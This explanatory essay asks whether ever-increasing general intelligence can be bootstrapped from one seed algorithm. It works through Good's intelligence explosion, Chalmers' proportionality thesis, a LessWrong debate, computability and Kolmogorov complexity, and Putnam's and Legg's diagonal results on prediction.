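# Can ever-increasing general intelligence be bootstrapped from a single algorithm?

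## What does it mean to bootstrap general intelligence from one algorithm?

In computing, to bootstrap is to use a small program to start a larger one. When someone switches on a computer, a few stored instructions load a larger program, which loads the operating system. Since the mid-twentieth century, people have asked whether intelligence could start the same way. Someone would write one program, which would improve itself or write a better program to replace it, and the improved program would do the same, and so on. Could such a chain raise general intelligence without limit, or does the first program limit how far the chain can go? Some critics answer that algorithms alone are not enough, whatever the first program is.

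### Good's argument and the seed algorithm

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He argued that people would never need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine. He expected that machine to run on vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess what principles its machine-designed successors would use.

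The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the steps in Good's paragraph. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a machine better than any that people could design. People designed the first machine, so it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows. Chalmers numbers the machines AI₁, AI₂, AI₃ and so on, and lets δ be the proportion by which AI₁ is more intelligent than its makers. If every machine can make one that is more intelligent than itself by at least that proportion, then enough steps will reach any chosen multiple of human intelligence.

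The case for bootstrapping depends mostly on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He argues that the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if each generation improves less than the one before, or if a more intelligent machine is no better at design.

Good began with a machine already far more intelligent than humans, but a later version of the idea begins much lower. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) used the term "seed AI", which he coined, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on a web forum about reasoning and AI, defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help, and that probably starts with very little intelligence. The seed algorithm is the fixed program from which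 this process starts. Chalmers grants that the process could in principle start well below the human level, though his clearest example of a system that could start it is the human one.

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves the system that makes the next improvement, so it gets better at improving itself. Many programs change themselves without doing this. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of viruses that rewrite their own code to hide from detection but gain no ability by it. Other programs tune their own settings and do get better at a task, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Yampolskiy shows how easily recursive self-improvement stalls with the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If the compiler is run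 on its own code, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient, the second a further 3%, and after a few more passes it would stop improving. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term far more loosely, to cover everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it.

### Algorithms and what they can compute

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer program can carry out, such as long division. Algorithms here make no random choices unless stated otherwise.

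A problem is computable if some program always finishes with the correct answer. Finding the *n*th prime number is computable, because a program can test 2, 3, 4 and so on until it has counted *n* primes. Deciding whether any given program will eventually stop is not computable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Turing needed an exact description of a computer for such proofs. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules, an endless tape divided into squares, and a head that reads one square at a time, writes a symbol on it, and moves left or right. A few rules are enough to add one to a binary number. The head starts at the right-hand end and moves left, changing each 1 to a 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank square, where it writes a 1 and stops. This changes 1011 to 1100.

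The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine could work out anything a person could work out by following exact rules with pencil and paper. For example, it could calculate income tax as a clerk does from printed instructions. Nobody can prove the thesis, because it relates the everyday notion of "following exact rules" to a mathematical one. The evidence for it is that the other exact definitions of computation that logicians proposed in the 1930s cover the same computations as the Turing machine, as do the general-purpose programming languages developed since. A successor may therefore be far faster and cleverer than its seed and still be a program that a Turing machine can run.

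The endless tape is an idealisation. Yampolskiy argues that the speed of light, quantum noise and the supply of matter put a definite upper limit on intelligence. Chalmers also accepts that physics would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, though he doubts that human brains are anywhere near the limit. If the physical world allows only a finite amount of computing, intelligence cannot increase without limit. Computability theory bears on the harder question of whether a limit would remain if memory and time were unlimited.

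Kolmogorov complexity, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million bits that alternates 0 and 1 has a small K, because "print 01 half a million times" produces it. The record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million, because few strings have programs much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than *n* bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has such a program. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. K doesn't measure running time, so a program of a few lines may need centuries to print its object.

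### How a program of fixed text can learn, and write other programs

Turing (1950) argued that a machine can learn while its basic rules stay fixed, because learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. His argument bears on whether a seed algorithm whose text never changes could do more than its programmers put there, a doubt that goes back to Ada Lovelace, who held that a machine could only do what we tell it to do. Turing admitted that learning looks paradoxical in a machine, because it seems to change the machine's rules, yet those rules cannot change if they determine how the machine will react whatever happens to it.

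For example, suppose a program guesses the next bit of a sequence by looking at the last three bits and choosing whichever bit has followed them most often so far, or 0 if it has no relevant counts. On the sequence 001001001…, it guesses wrong twice and never again. The program's code stays the same throughout, but its guesses change because its table of counts changes.

Turing estimated that writing out an adult mind by hand might take sixty programmers fifty years. He proposed instead to program a child's mind, with "little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and to educate it. He didn't expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would try one, change it and try again. This would resemble evolution but go faster, because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix.

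A program whose text is fixed can also write other programs. A program is a string of symbols, so a few lines of code can print all possible programs in order of length, and the list will eventually contain every program that anyone will ever write. A universal Turing machine can run any of them, because it can carry out the rules of any other Turing machine once they are written on its tape. The difficulty is choosing which programs to keep, and Yampolskiy describes two approaches. Brute force goes through all source code up to some length and keeps whatever it can prove to be an improvement, which would take far too much computing in practice. The alternative is a system with enough scientific competence to design and test its own replacement. In 2015, he considered whether any system can deliberately invent one more capable than itself to be the fundamental open problem of the field.

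### Closed and open systems

Turing's child machine has a teacher, and what it can learn depends heavily on what the teacher supplies. Turing observed that if the teacher communicates only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the machine cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He also wanted richer channels, such as instructions in a symbolic language.

A closed system is a program that runs with no data, random bits, tests or help from outside. For example, a program that contains the rules of chess and plays against itself for a year, without random moves, is closed. An open system may read libraries, run experiments, take corrections from people or simply toss coins.

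In a closed system, the seed determines every successor, just as a short program for π determines every digit, even if the results surprise people. In an open system, a successor can contain things that weren't in the seed, and an improvement may come more from new measurements than from the algorithm that processed them. Yampolskiy left open whether recursive self-improvement could happen in isolation or would need the internet, people or other AI systems. He classed improvement by teams of people and programs separately, as "indirect" recursive improvement. So a proof that closed systems face some limit need not apply to a laboratory of researchers and their software, and success in that laboratory is weak evidence about what the software could do alone.

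### Three meanings of "unbounded"

People who say that self-improvement could go on without bound may have any of these claims in mind:

- (a) each successor is stronger than the last, for ever;
- (b) the successors eventually pass any level that another program could reach;
- (c) some successor is the strongest possible program.

Suppose the successors score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, with the *n*th scoring 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Each score is higher than the one before, and the scores approach 1 but never reach it. If some other program scores 1, no successor will match it. In this case (a) is true and (b) is false.

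Good's argument gives a reason to think that the next machine will be better, but not by any particular amount, so the gains could shrink with each generation. This is why Chalmers had to add the proportionality thesis. He gives an example of how the thesis might fail: a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, these gains compound to only about 21%. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the pessimistic case an "intelligence fizzle" and describes it alongside two more explosive ones. In the fizzle, an AI that puts work *w* into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of *w*. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.91464, and reinvesting again raises it to 6.91465.

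Suppose instead that the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If every program has some finite score, this chain eventually passes all of them, so (a) and (b) both hold. But (c) fails, as it must whenever (a) holds, because once a successor is the strongest possible, the next one cannot be stronger. (b) can also hold without (a). A chain that scores 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on eventually passes every level, even though every other step lowers the score. Yampolskiy warns that it may be impossible to guarantee against even temporary losses if the range of possible designs has local peaks, which are designs that any small change makes worse.

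A chain can also fail to surpass its rivals even without a numerical ceiling. For example, if each program in a chain masters one more board game than the last, the programs improve forever but never surpass one that translates Latin.

How fast a chain climbs is a separate question from how high it gets. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* distinguishes growth faster than any exponential from growth that would reach infinity at a fixed date, and treats such a date as a sign that the model must break down before then. Steep curves have misled people before, and the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives an example in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. A 1960 model predicted that the human population would become infinite by 2026, whereas the 2019 projections he cites have it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

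### Stronger at what?

All three claims depend on the word "stronger", but there is no agreed measure of general intelligence to define it. Thorstad requires anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion to name the quantity that is supposed to grow. He takes seriously doubts that "general intelligence" is a coherent notion, but grants that it is for the sake of argument because his own objections concern growth. Chalmers offers a way to do without the notion, which is to ask whether a capacity that can be used to improve itself, such as programming skill, rises together with another capacity that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning.

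Some of the dependence on a measure is harmless. Chalmers points out that if the argument for an explosion succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version. Suppose we replace each score *n* of the machines that scored 1, 2, 3 and so on with 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The same machines now score 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, so their scores never reach 1, whereas before they rose without limit. Claims (a), (b) and (c) still hold because they only compare programs with one another, and rescaling preserves the order. For example, a rival that scored 5 now scores 31/32, and the sixth machine still beats it. It is therefore safer to judge a chain by which programs it overtakes than by how high it scores.

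The choice of tasks matters much more. Yampolskiy uses the example of checkers, which researchers have solved. If intelligence is measured only by checkers, a strongest possible program exists, and a chain of programs that reaches it can't improve further. At the other extreme are problems that no amount of intelligence will solve. A general measure has to combine many tasks, and an improvement in one may come with a loss in another. If a successor is better at algebra but worse at French, somebody has to decide how to weigh the two. Each formal measure that theorists have proposed includes a weighting of this kind, so the same chain of programs can improve under one measure and decline under another.

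## Why would algorithms alone not be enough?

Some critics of bootstrapping doubt that algorithms can keep finding better algorithms without help from something that is not an algorithm. The LessWrong user benjayk argued this in *AI is not enough* (2012), a short post that readers voted down to a score of −37. It drew many critical replies, and benjayk answered a good number of them, changing the argument along the way. One commenter remarked that such arguments were common in early discussions of AI.

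### The argument and its premises

In *AI is not enough*, benjayk argues that an algorithm for solving a problem can be found only by another algorithm or by something non-algorithmic. An AI has only algorithms to work with, so it must use another algorithm. But something must have found that algorithm too. If program A wrote a chess program, program B may have written program A, but the series cannot go back forever. So something non-algorithmic must have found the first algorithm.

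However powerful a seed algorithm people find, benjayk expects there will be more powerful ones that no known algorithm can find. People found the first seed, so they may well find another. Even if an AI improved itself 100,000 times, a better seed would still catch up with it.

With an addition that benjayk made in the comments, the argument has five premises:

- (1) An algorithm is found either by another algorithm or by something non-algorithmic.
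- (2) The chain of algorithms that find algorithms must start with something non-algorithmic.
- (3) No single algorithm is the most powerful.
- (4) The non-algorithmic order behind the laws of nature is still active and can always yield stronger seeds.
- (5) An AI has only algorithms at its disposal.

The post concludes that AI could not drive ever-increasing general intelligence alone, or even drive most of the growth. It still predicts that intelligence will keep growing, through the interaction of human and animal intuition, the precision of machines and the order of the non-living universe.

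The premises allow claim (a), that each successor is stronger than the last for ever, which is what "ever-increasing" sounds like. An AI that a rival has overtaken can still go on improving. Premise 3 rules out claim (c), that some successor is the strongest possible program, because under that premise no such program exists. The AI that falls behind a better seed is a counterexample to claim (b), that the successors eventually pass any level another program could reach, if it never catches up.

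### Must the chain start with something non-algorithmic?

One commenter was willing to grant premise 2 but denied that it has any bearing on the future. If the "Finger of God" implants intelligence in a computer once, that computer can design something more intelligent, which can design something more intelligent still. The start of the chain is non-algorithmic, but every later step can be algorithmic. Similarly, somebody has to press a computer's power button, but not again for each program that loads. Yudkowsky's seed AI also starts with people, who write the seed, so premise 2 is not an objection to it.

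The same commenter conceded that there might always be some better AI that algorithms can't produce, but asked, "So what?" The possibility of a stronger AI doesn't make an existing one less useful or dangerous.

Another commenter applied the same regress argument to non-algorithmic means. If people solve problems by such means, something must have found them, and if that was also non-algorithmic, something must have found it too. By the same reasoning, the chain has to start with something algorithmic. If both arguments were sound, algorithms and non-algorithmic means would each need the other to come first, so neither could ever have arisen. Both arguments wrongly assume that whatever finds a solution must itself have been found by something.

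In reply, benjayk suggested that the chain could end in something fundamentally indeterminate, as quantum mechanics may hint. That would stop the regress by allowing something that had no finder, but then the first algorithm might have had none either. An indeterminate event could even produce an algorithm directly, since a series of coin tosses gives a string of bits and some strings of bits are programs.

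A third reply traced the chain back through history. People write the rules of a computer, human brains produce what people write, and culture and evolution shaped the brains. Evolution in turn follows the laws of nature, which are also algorithmic as far as anyone knows. benjayk took this to mean that the first algorithm came either from God or from nowhere, both of which seemed ridiculous. But as another commenter pointed out, the origin of the laws of nature is a puzzle for everyone, and a word such as "emergence" does not solve it. Natural selection, which is part of this history, also produced eyes without anyone having chosen it as a method.

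### What counts as an algorithm?

Premise 1 is safe only if "algorithm" keeps the same meaning throughout, and several commenters thought it did not. With a single meaning, the premise looks safe because whatever finds an algorithm either is an algorithm or is not.

One commenter distinguished two senses of "algorithm". An "Algorithm-1" provably accomplishes an identifiable task, perhaps with a known margin of error, as long division does. An "Algorithm-2" is any describable process that sometimes finishes, such as a rule of thumb, with or without a guarantee or a clear goal. Which sense applies can depend on the observer, since a page of unintelligible code is an Algorithm-2 until somebody works out what it does and why it works. A second commenter added an "Algorithm-3", a deterministic process that always finishes with an output.

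Nobody has an Algorithm-1 for designing AI, but an Algorithm-2 might still succeed, and might even produce an Algorithm-1. For example, a program could alter code at random, run the results in isolation and pass the promising ones to a theorem prover. It might run for years and find nothing, but anything it did output would come with a proof.

Each sense of "algorithm" weakens a different premise. If an algorithm is a method with a guarantee, premise 2 is plausible, because a chain of guaranteed methods may well begin with guesswork. But premise 5 is then false, because computers can guess. If an algorithm is any procedure that a program can carry out, premise 5 is plausible for a program that runs alone, but the regress gives no reason to believe premise 2, because a program could do the initial guesswork.

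Much of the thread was about whether human thinking is algorithmic. According to benjayk, making a cup of tea involves no precise step-by-step method. One commenter replied with such a method: check for water, check for tea bags, and go to the shop if there are none. Another described doing mathematics by asking questions like those in George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as whether a simpler version of the problem exists, and then consulting a "black box" that judges the result. This commenter could not see inside the box but did not take that as evidence against an algorithm, and benjayk replied that it was not evidence for one either.

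That reply is fair. The commenter's positive reason was that it should be possible to simulate a brain accurately, neuron by neuron, and that any general-purpose computer could run the simulation. This is an expectation, and nobody in the thread claimed to have such a simulation. A more sympathetic reader of the post observed that AI researchers tend to assume human abilities are algorithmic and hope to justify the assumption by building the programs.

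Critics of AI need to say what a non-algorithmic process would be. A task can be precisely defined even if no algorithm can perform it, and deciding whether any given program will eventually stop is an example. So benjayk was wrong to claim that nobody can precisely define a non-algorithmic process because the definition would turn it into an algorithm. But benjayk was right that a program can reproduce any finite record of events by containing a copy of it. The record of what a person did, however inspired, therefore cannot by itself prove that no algorithm was responsible.

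### The concession and the repair

One commenter described the universe as a single algorithm that has been running since the beginning, made up of the laws of physics and perhaps a source of random numbers. In response, benjayk wrote, "I see in which case my argument fails". If the laws of nature are an algorithm that simply exists, the chain starts before anyone builds a computer, and everything later could come from that algorithm, including people, seed AIs and the axioms of arithmetic.

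The thread contains two attempts to save the conclusion. In the smaller one, benjayk pointed out that nobody knows the universe's algorithm, so nobody can use it to work out the best seed. Benjayk also argued that a better seed might need entirely new code, which an old seed could not write without deleting itself or building on the part being replaced, and that people avoid this problem because they do not know their own algorithm. But a program can write an unrelated program in a separate file, test it there and only then shut itself down. It is also easy to build a program that has no access to its own code.

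Premise 4 is the larger repair. The laws of nature are not arbitrary, benjayk argued, so a deeper order must lie behind them. No algorithm could be the source of that order, because it would itself be arbitrary. There is no reason to think the order stopped acting once the laws were in place, so it should still be active now. It can always yield stronger seeds, because no algorithm is the most powerful.

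Another commenter had already asked why the laws should not be arbitrary, since the universe has no goals to choose them by. Benjayk thought it obvious that they are not arbitrary, and acknowledged that the two now disagreed about worldview. The repair also makes the regress irrelevant. If an active non-algorithmic order can always supply stronger seeds than any AI can find, it does not matter how the first algorithm arose. Without such an order, a non-algorithmic start in the distant past does not limit what AI can do afterwards.

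### Could a program find the axioms of arithmetic?

The post's second argument does not depend on the regress. The Peano axioms, the usual axioms for the natural numbers, state among other things that 0 is a natural number and that every natural number has a successor. According to benjayk, no algorithm can derive these axioms from anything weaker, yet people simply see that they make sense. So even the best AI would miss some very simple principles, because a program cannot go beyond the axioms it already has.

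A commenter replied that "derive" has two meanings here. Within a formal system, people and programs alike can obtain the axioms only by starting with them or with others that imply them. Peano arrived at his axioms in some other way, and nobody has shown that a program could not do something similar.

*Generative Logic* (Sergeev, 2025) describes a program that derives results within a system. A person or an AI agent supplies the definition of the natural numbers, including zero, the successor function, addition and multiplication. The program combines these into 1,001 conjectures, throws out those that conflict with known facts such as small addition tables, and tries to prove the rest. It has derived the basic laws of arithmetic without being given them, but it was given the definition of number at the start.

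A much older program came closer to what Peano did. Douglas Lenat's AM (Automated Mathematician) began with 250 hand-written rules of thumb and about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, which did not include numbers (Lenat, 1977, *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*). *AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) explains how the program reached numbers. AM picked pairs of objects at random to see whether they were equal sets, and very few were. One of its rules was that if a concept has very few examples, a more general concept might be more interesting, so AM loosened the test for equality in several ways. One of the looser tests required only that two collections have the same size. The sets {a, b, c} and {x, y, z} are not equal, but they pass this test because both have three members. AM based the natural numbers on this relation, defined addition and multiplication, isolated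 the primes, and conjectured that every number has a unique prime factorisation.

AM's route to numbers is evidence against the idea that a program can never acquire a basic concept it did not start with. But AM did not reach Peano's axioms, which require infinitely many numbers. It could not prove anything and never formed a formal notion of infinity. Lenat had also chosen its starting concepts and rules, which matters because benjayk accepted that a program could produce new axioms "on a meta-level" but objected that they would still come from the old ones. In that broad sense, the objection is true of any closed system, and it may equally be true of Peano if his brain worked by rules.

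Lenat also found that AM's rules worked less well as its concepts moved further from the ones it began with. He blamed the lack of rules for making new rules, and noted that this would matter only in an open-ended, bootstrapping task such as mathematical research. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) explains that AM's successor, EURISKO, treated its rules of thumb as concepts like any others, so that rules could create, modify and rate other rules. The same paper describes a more recent system in which a language model writes and evolves the programs that rate how interesting a concept is. But HR, a system from 2000, still relied on manually curated rules, according to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025).

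There is also a direct counterexample to the claim that a program cannot go beyond its axioms. Let T₀ be Peano's axioms, and let Con(T₀) be the statement, written as a claim about numbers, that no contradiction follows from them. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so adding Con(T₀) as an axiom gives a theory T₁ that proves something T₀ cannot. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) describes how repeating this step with the rule Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + Con(Tₙ) makes each theory strictly stronger than the one before. A short program could print these axioms forever. But the starting axioms must be sound, meaning that everything they prove is true, and applying the rule does not verify this.

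Every theory in the series is incomplete, as *The logic of Turing progressions* (2016) points out. Turing, who introduced the method, extended it past all the finite stages by combining T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one theory and adding the statement that this theory is consistent. Continuing further requires a system of labels for the infinite stages. He proved that, with the right label, the method can prove any true statement of the form "every number passes this test", where a program can carry out the test. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. But he judged the theorem "of no value", as *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) recounts, because whoever picks the label has already assumed that the statement is true. No program can pick the right label for every true statement without also accepting false ones. If people could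 do so reliably, they would have an ability that no algorithm has, but nobody has shown that they can.

### Running every program in turn

Since a short program can list all programs, one might hope to find a better seed by trying them all. Dovetailing interleaves their steps so that the search doesn't get stuck on the first program that never stops, as it would if it ran them one after another. It runs one step of program 1, then a second step of program 1 and the first step of program 2, then one more step of each and the first step of program 3, and so on. Every program eventually gets as many steps as it needs.

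Benjayk objected that dovetailing does not solve any problem, because something still has to select the useful program. A commenter agreed in part, noting that dovetailing runs programs that never finish as well as those that do, and that no algorithm can separate the two groups. But for some problems, the search does not require knowing in advance which program is useful.

The commenter's example was 3-SAT, where the task is to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has three parts, such as "*x* is true or *y* is true or *z* is false". With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, but checking any one is quick. The commenter's program dovetails through all programs, checks each output against the conditions, and stops at the first one that satisfies them all.

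How long this takes depends on whether a fast program for 3-SAT exists, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Such a program exists if P = NP, the unproven claim that whenever a program can check answers fast, some program can also find them fast. Suppose this program is number *k* on the list and needs *t* steps. The dovetailer finishes those steps within about (*k* + *t*)²/2 steps of its own, not counting the time for checking. Since *k* doesn't depend on the size of the problem, and squaring a fixed power gives another fixed power, the whole search is also fast. It finds a solution whenever one exists, without anyone having to identify program *k*.

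In practice the method is too slow to be useful. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, in which case the search would still find solutions, but not quickly. Even if P = NP, the search would have to go through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 shorter strings before reaching a program 1,000 bits long. Others in the thread noted that better searches can skip strings that break the rules of a programming language, or build new programs from parts of old ones. One commenter cited work at the University of Illinois that used a large body of example code to produce small programs from their descriptions in a manual.

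For benjayk, asking where these search methods came from, if not from another algorithm, restarted the regress. A commenter replied that the regress went back only one step, to the people who chose the method. People try a few methods and stop when one is good enough. The 3-SAT search can do the same because a few lines of code can check whether an answer is right. A self-improving program also needs a procedure, called a gate, to decide whether to accept a proposed successor, but there is no comparably simple check for greater general intelligence.

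### What would make the later premises true?

Premise 3 is true only if power is measured in a way that makes some other algorithm stronger than any given one. It is false if, for example, only skill at checkers counts. The conclusion also requires that the AI's successors cannot become those stronger algorithms. If they can, the lack of a strongest algorithm leaves them more room to improve.

Premise 4 is true only if nature contains a process that no program could reproduce, and that process is still at work and produces good seeds. This does not follow from premise 3, because a stronger seed can exist even if nothing in nature can find it. For example, radioactive decay may produce bits that no program can predict, but such bits are not usually good programs.

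Premise 5 is true only if the AI is a closed system. In the thread, benjayk accepted that a program could get new axioms from its users, but said it would then no longer be a "self-contained intelligence". An AI that reads a Geiger counter, runs experiments or works with researchers is not self-contained either. Under premise 4, a non-algorithmic order is active throughout nature, so it is presumably active in whatever an AI's instruments measure, and perhaps in its circuits. Anyone who holds premises 4 and 5 has to explain why that order can reach a human brain but not a machine.

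## Does every algorithm have a stronger rival?

Premise 3 is that no single algorithm is the most powerful. This is false for checkers but provably true for a much broader skill, predicting sequences of bits. A predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and always returns a guess at the next bit. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses on it. One predictor is stronger than another if it learns every sequence that the other learns and at least one more. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns 1101000…, where every later bit is 0, but not 010101…. The program described earlier, which guesses the bit that has usually followed the last three bits, learns both and is stronger.

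A predictor can learn only computable sequences, meaning those that some program can print bit by bit forever. If a predictor makes no mistakes after, say, the first hundred bits, a program that stores those bits can generate the rest by running the predictor and feeding each guess back to it.

Shane Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that a program acting to earn rewards has to predict which actions will bring them, so limits on predictors also limit such programs. Faster computers would not remove these limits, because Legg allows predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

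### Putnam's diagonal argument

In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on an inductive logic with a formula for how strongly any set of observations supports a prediction. Hilary Putnam objected in 1963 that such a formula would be the design for a "cleverest possible" learning machine, and that no such machine could exist. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) reconstructs the dispute.

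*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the modern form of the argument, which concerns predictors that state a probability for the next bit. For every computable predictor of this kind, there is a computable sequence on which its probabilities fail to converge on the actual bits.

The proof is a diagonal argument, which defeats a program by doing the opposite of what the program does at each step. For any computable predictor, it builds a sequence of bits. If the predictor gives a probability above 1/2 that the first bit is 1, the first bit is 0. Otherwise, it is 1. The predictor then receives that bit and predicts the next one, which is chosen by the same rule, and so on. The predictor never gives the bit that comes next a probability above 1/2, so it never converges.

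For example, the construction can be applied to a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After *n* bits, of which *k* were 1s, the rule assigns a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) to the next bit being 1.

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 under Laplace's rule | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 |
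| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 |

The result is 101010…, a simple pattern that Laplace's rule misses because it counts 1s without regard to their order. In general, the defeating sequence is computable if the predictor is, because a program can run a copy of the predictor at each step and print whichever bit the predictor rates as less likely.

A better predictor would detect the alternation, but another sequence would defeat it. The three-bit program learns 101010…, but if it guesses 0 whenever its counts are tied, it is wrong about every bit of the sequence that begins 111101111001.

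Carnap didn't accept that an inductive method has to detect every computable pattern. Sterkenburg recounts that Putnam's example was a law under which the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam held that scientists' existing methods could establish such a law, so a formula meant to capture those methods should be able to establish it too. Carnap answered that no physicist would take the law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws of finite span, in which each item depends on a fixed number of the items just before it.

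The choice matters for premise 3. If finite-span laws are deterministic, every sequence that obeys one eventually repeats. A program can list all such sequences and predict from the first one that fits the bits so far. It will learn every one of them, so no predictor could be stronger. Putnam's argument works because no program can list all computable sequences in this way.

### Could the hypotheses come from outside?

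Putnam thought scientists escape the argument because they propose theories. Suppose people propose hypotheses over time, and a method always uses the earliest one that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, the method will eventually adopt and keep it. Putnam's example resembles benjayk's claim that an AI needs help from something that is not an algorithm.

Sterkenburg replies that Putnam compared two different things. The method is only a framework until someone specifies where the hypotheses come from. If a program supplies them, the method and the program together form a computable predictor, so the diagonal argument applies to it. If people supply them, the method can learn every computable sequence only if people would eventually propose every computable hypothesis, and nobody has shown that they would.

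Belot explains in *Mechanical Turkeys* why no program can print a complete list of the programs that turn any number into another number and always finish. If one could, someone could write a new program that, given the number *k*, runs the *k*th program on the list with *k* as its input and adds 1 to the answer. The new program always finishes, but it differs from the *k*th program on the input *k*, so it is nowhere on the list. Starting with a list of all programs doesn't help, because no program can remove exactly those that don't always finish.

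More powerful predictors have the same problem. An oracle is an imagined device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether any given program halts. A predictor with this halting oracle can learn every computable sequence. But Sterkenburg notes that the diagonal proof still applies, because a program with the same oracle can print a sequence that defeats the predictor. The same is true of stronger oracles. If premise 3 counts against algorithms because each has a better rival, it counts equally against predictors that use any of these oracles.

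### How complex is the defeating sequence?

Legg studied predictors that name the next bit instead of giving a probability. For these, the construction produces a sequence on which every guess is wrong. A program can print this sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess. If the shortest program for the predictor has 5,000 bits and the extra code takes 200, the Kolmogorov complexity K of the sequence is at most 5,200. In general, K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + *c*, where *c* is the same for every predictor.

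Random guessing does not avoid the problem. Legg considers a predictor that uses coin tosses to choose its guesses. Another program can simulate this predictor, estimate how likely it is to guess 1, and print whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor is then right no more than about half the time. The sequence is still computable, because the program that prints it does not need to toss coins.

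Small predictors can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s has a K of about a million, but a program that always guesses 0 learns it. However, a small predictor cannot learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Legg proves that a predictor that learns all sequences with K up to *n* must have a K of at least *n* minus a constant. The sequence that defeats the predictor must have a K above *n*, or the predictor would have learned it. But that sequence is at most *c* bits more complex than the predictor, so the predictor has a K of more than *n* − *c*.

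Predictors of nearly this minimum size exist. Of the programs with up to *n* bits, some print forever and the rest eventually stop printing. The predictor's code contains *h*, the number that print forever. To guess bit *k* + 1, the predictor runs all the programs side by side until *h* of them have each printed *k* + 1 bits. Among these, it takes the first program, in a fixed order, whose first *k* bits match the sequence so far, and copies its next bit. Once *k* is large enough, only the programs that print forever get that far, and those that print a different sequence have already failed to match the data, so every guess from then on is right.

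For *n* = 1,000, *h* fits into 1,001 bits. The predictor also needs a fixed amount of code and about 20 bits to mark where *h* ends. But no program can compute *h* for every *n*. If one could, the predictor would need only *n*, which takes about ten bits to write for *n* = 1,000, and Legg's theorem rules out such small predictors when *n* is large.

One of Legg's other results makes the theorem less worrying in practice. Suppose a program prints a sequence and, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to print the *n*th bit. A single short predictor learns every such sequence. After seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits so far. The sequence that defeats this predictor must therefore take longer than this to compute, and no real computer could produce much of it. The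 predictor is also far too slow to use, since it would need up to about 5 × 10³⁰ steps to guess the 51st bit. But it can learn every sequence that a computer will ever print at a practical speed, so although Premise 3 remains true, a stronger rival differs from this predictor only on sequences that are practically impossible to compute.

### Building the stronger rival

A predictor that learns a sequence another cannot learn need not be stronger. A program that always guesses 1 learns 111…, unlike one that always guesses 0, but it fails on 000…, which the other program learns. Legg's lemmas guarantee only that when a predictor fails on a sequence, some other predictor learns it, and this other predictor may learn nothing else.

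A strictly stronger rival is nevertheless easy to build from any predictor *p*. The rival predicts the opposite of *p* as long as the bits so far match *p*'s defeating sequence. Once a bit differs, the rival copies *p* forever.

The rival always returns a guess, because *p* does. It never makes a mistake on the defeating sequence, since each bit of that sequence is by design the opposite of *p*'s guess. Any sequence that *p* learns must differ from the defeating sequence at some point. Up to that point the rival may make extra mistakes, but only finitely many, and afterwards it makes the same guesses as *p*. So the rival learns every sequence that *p* learns, and the defeating sequence as well.

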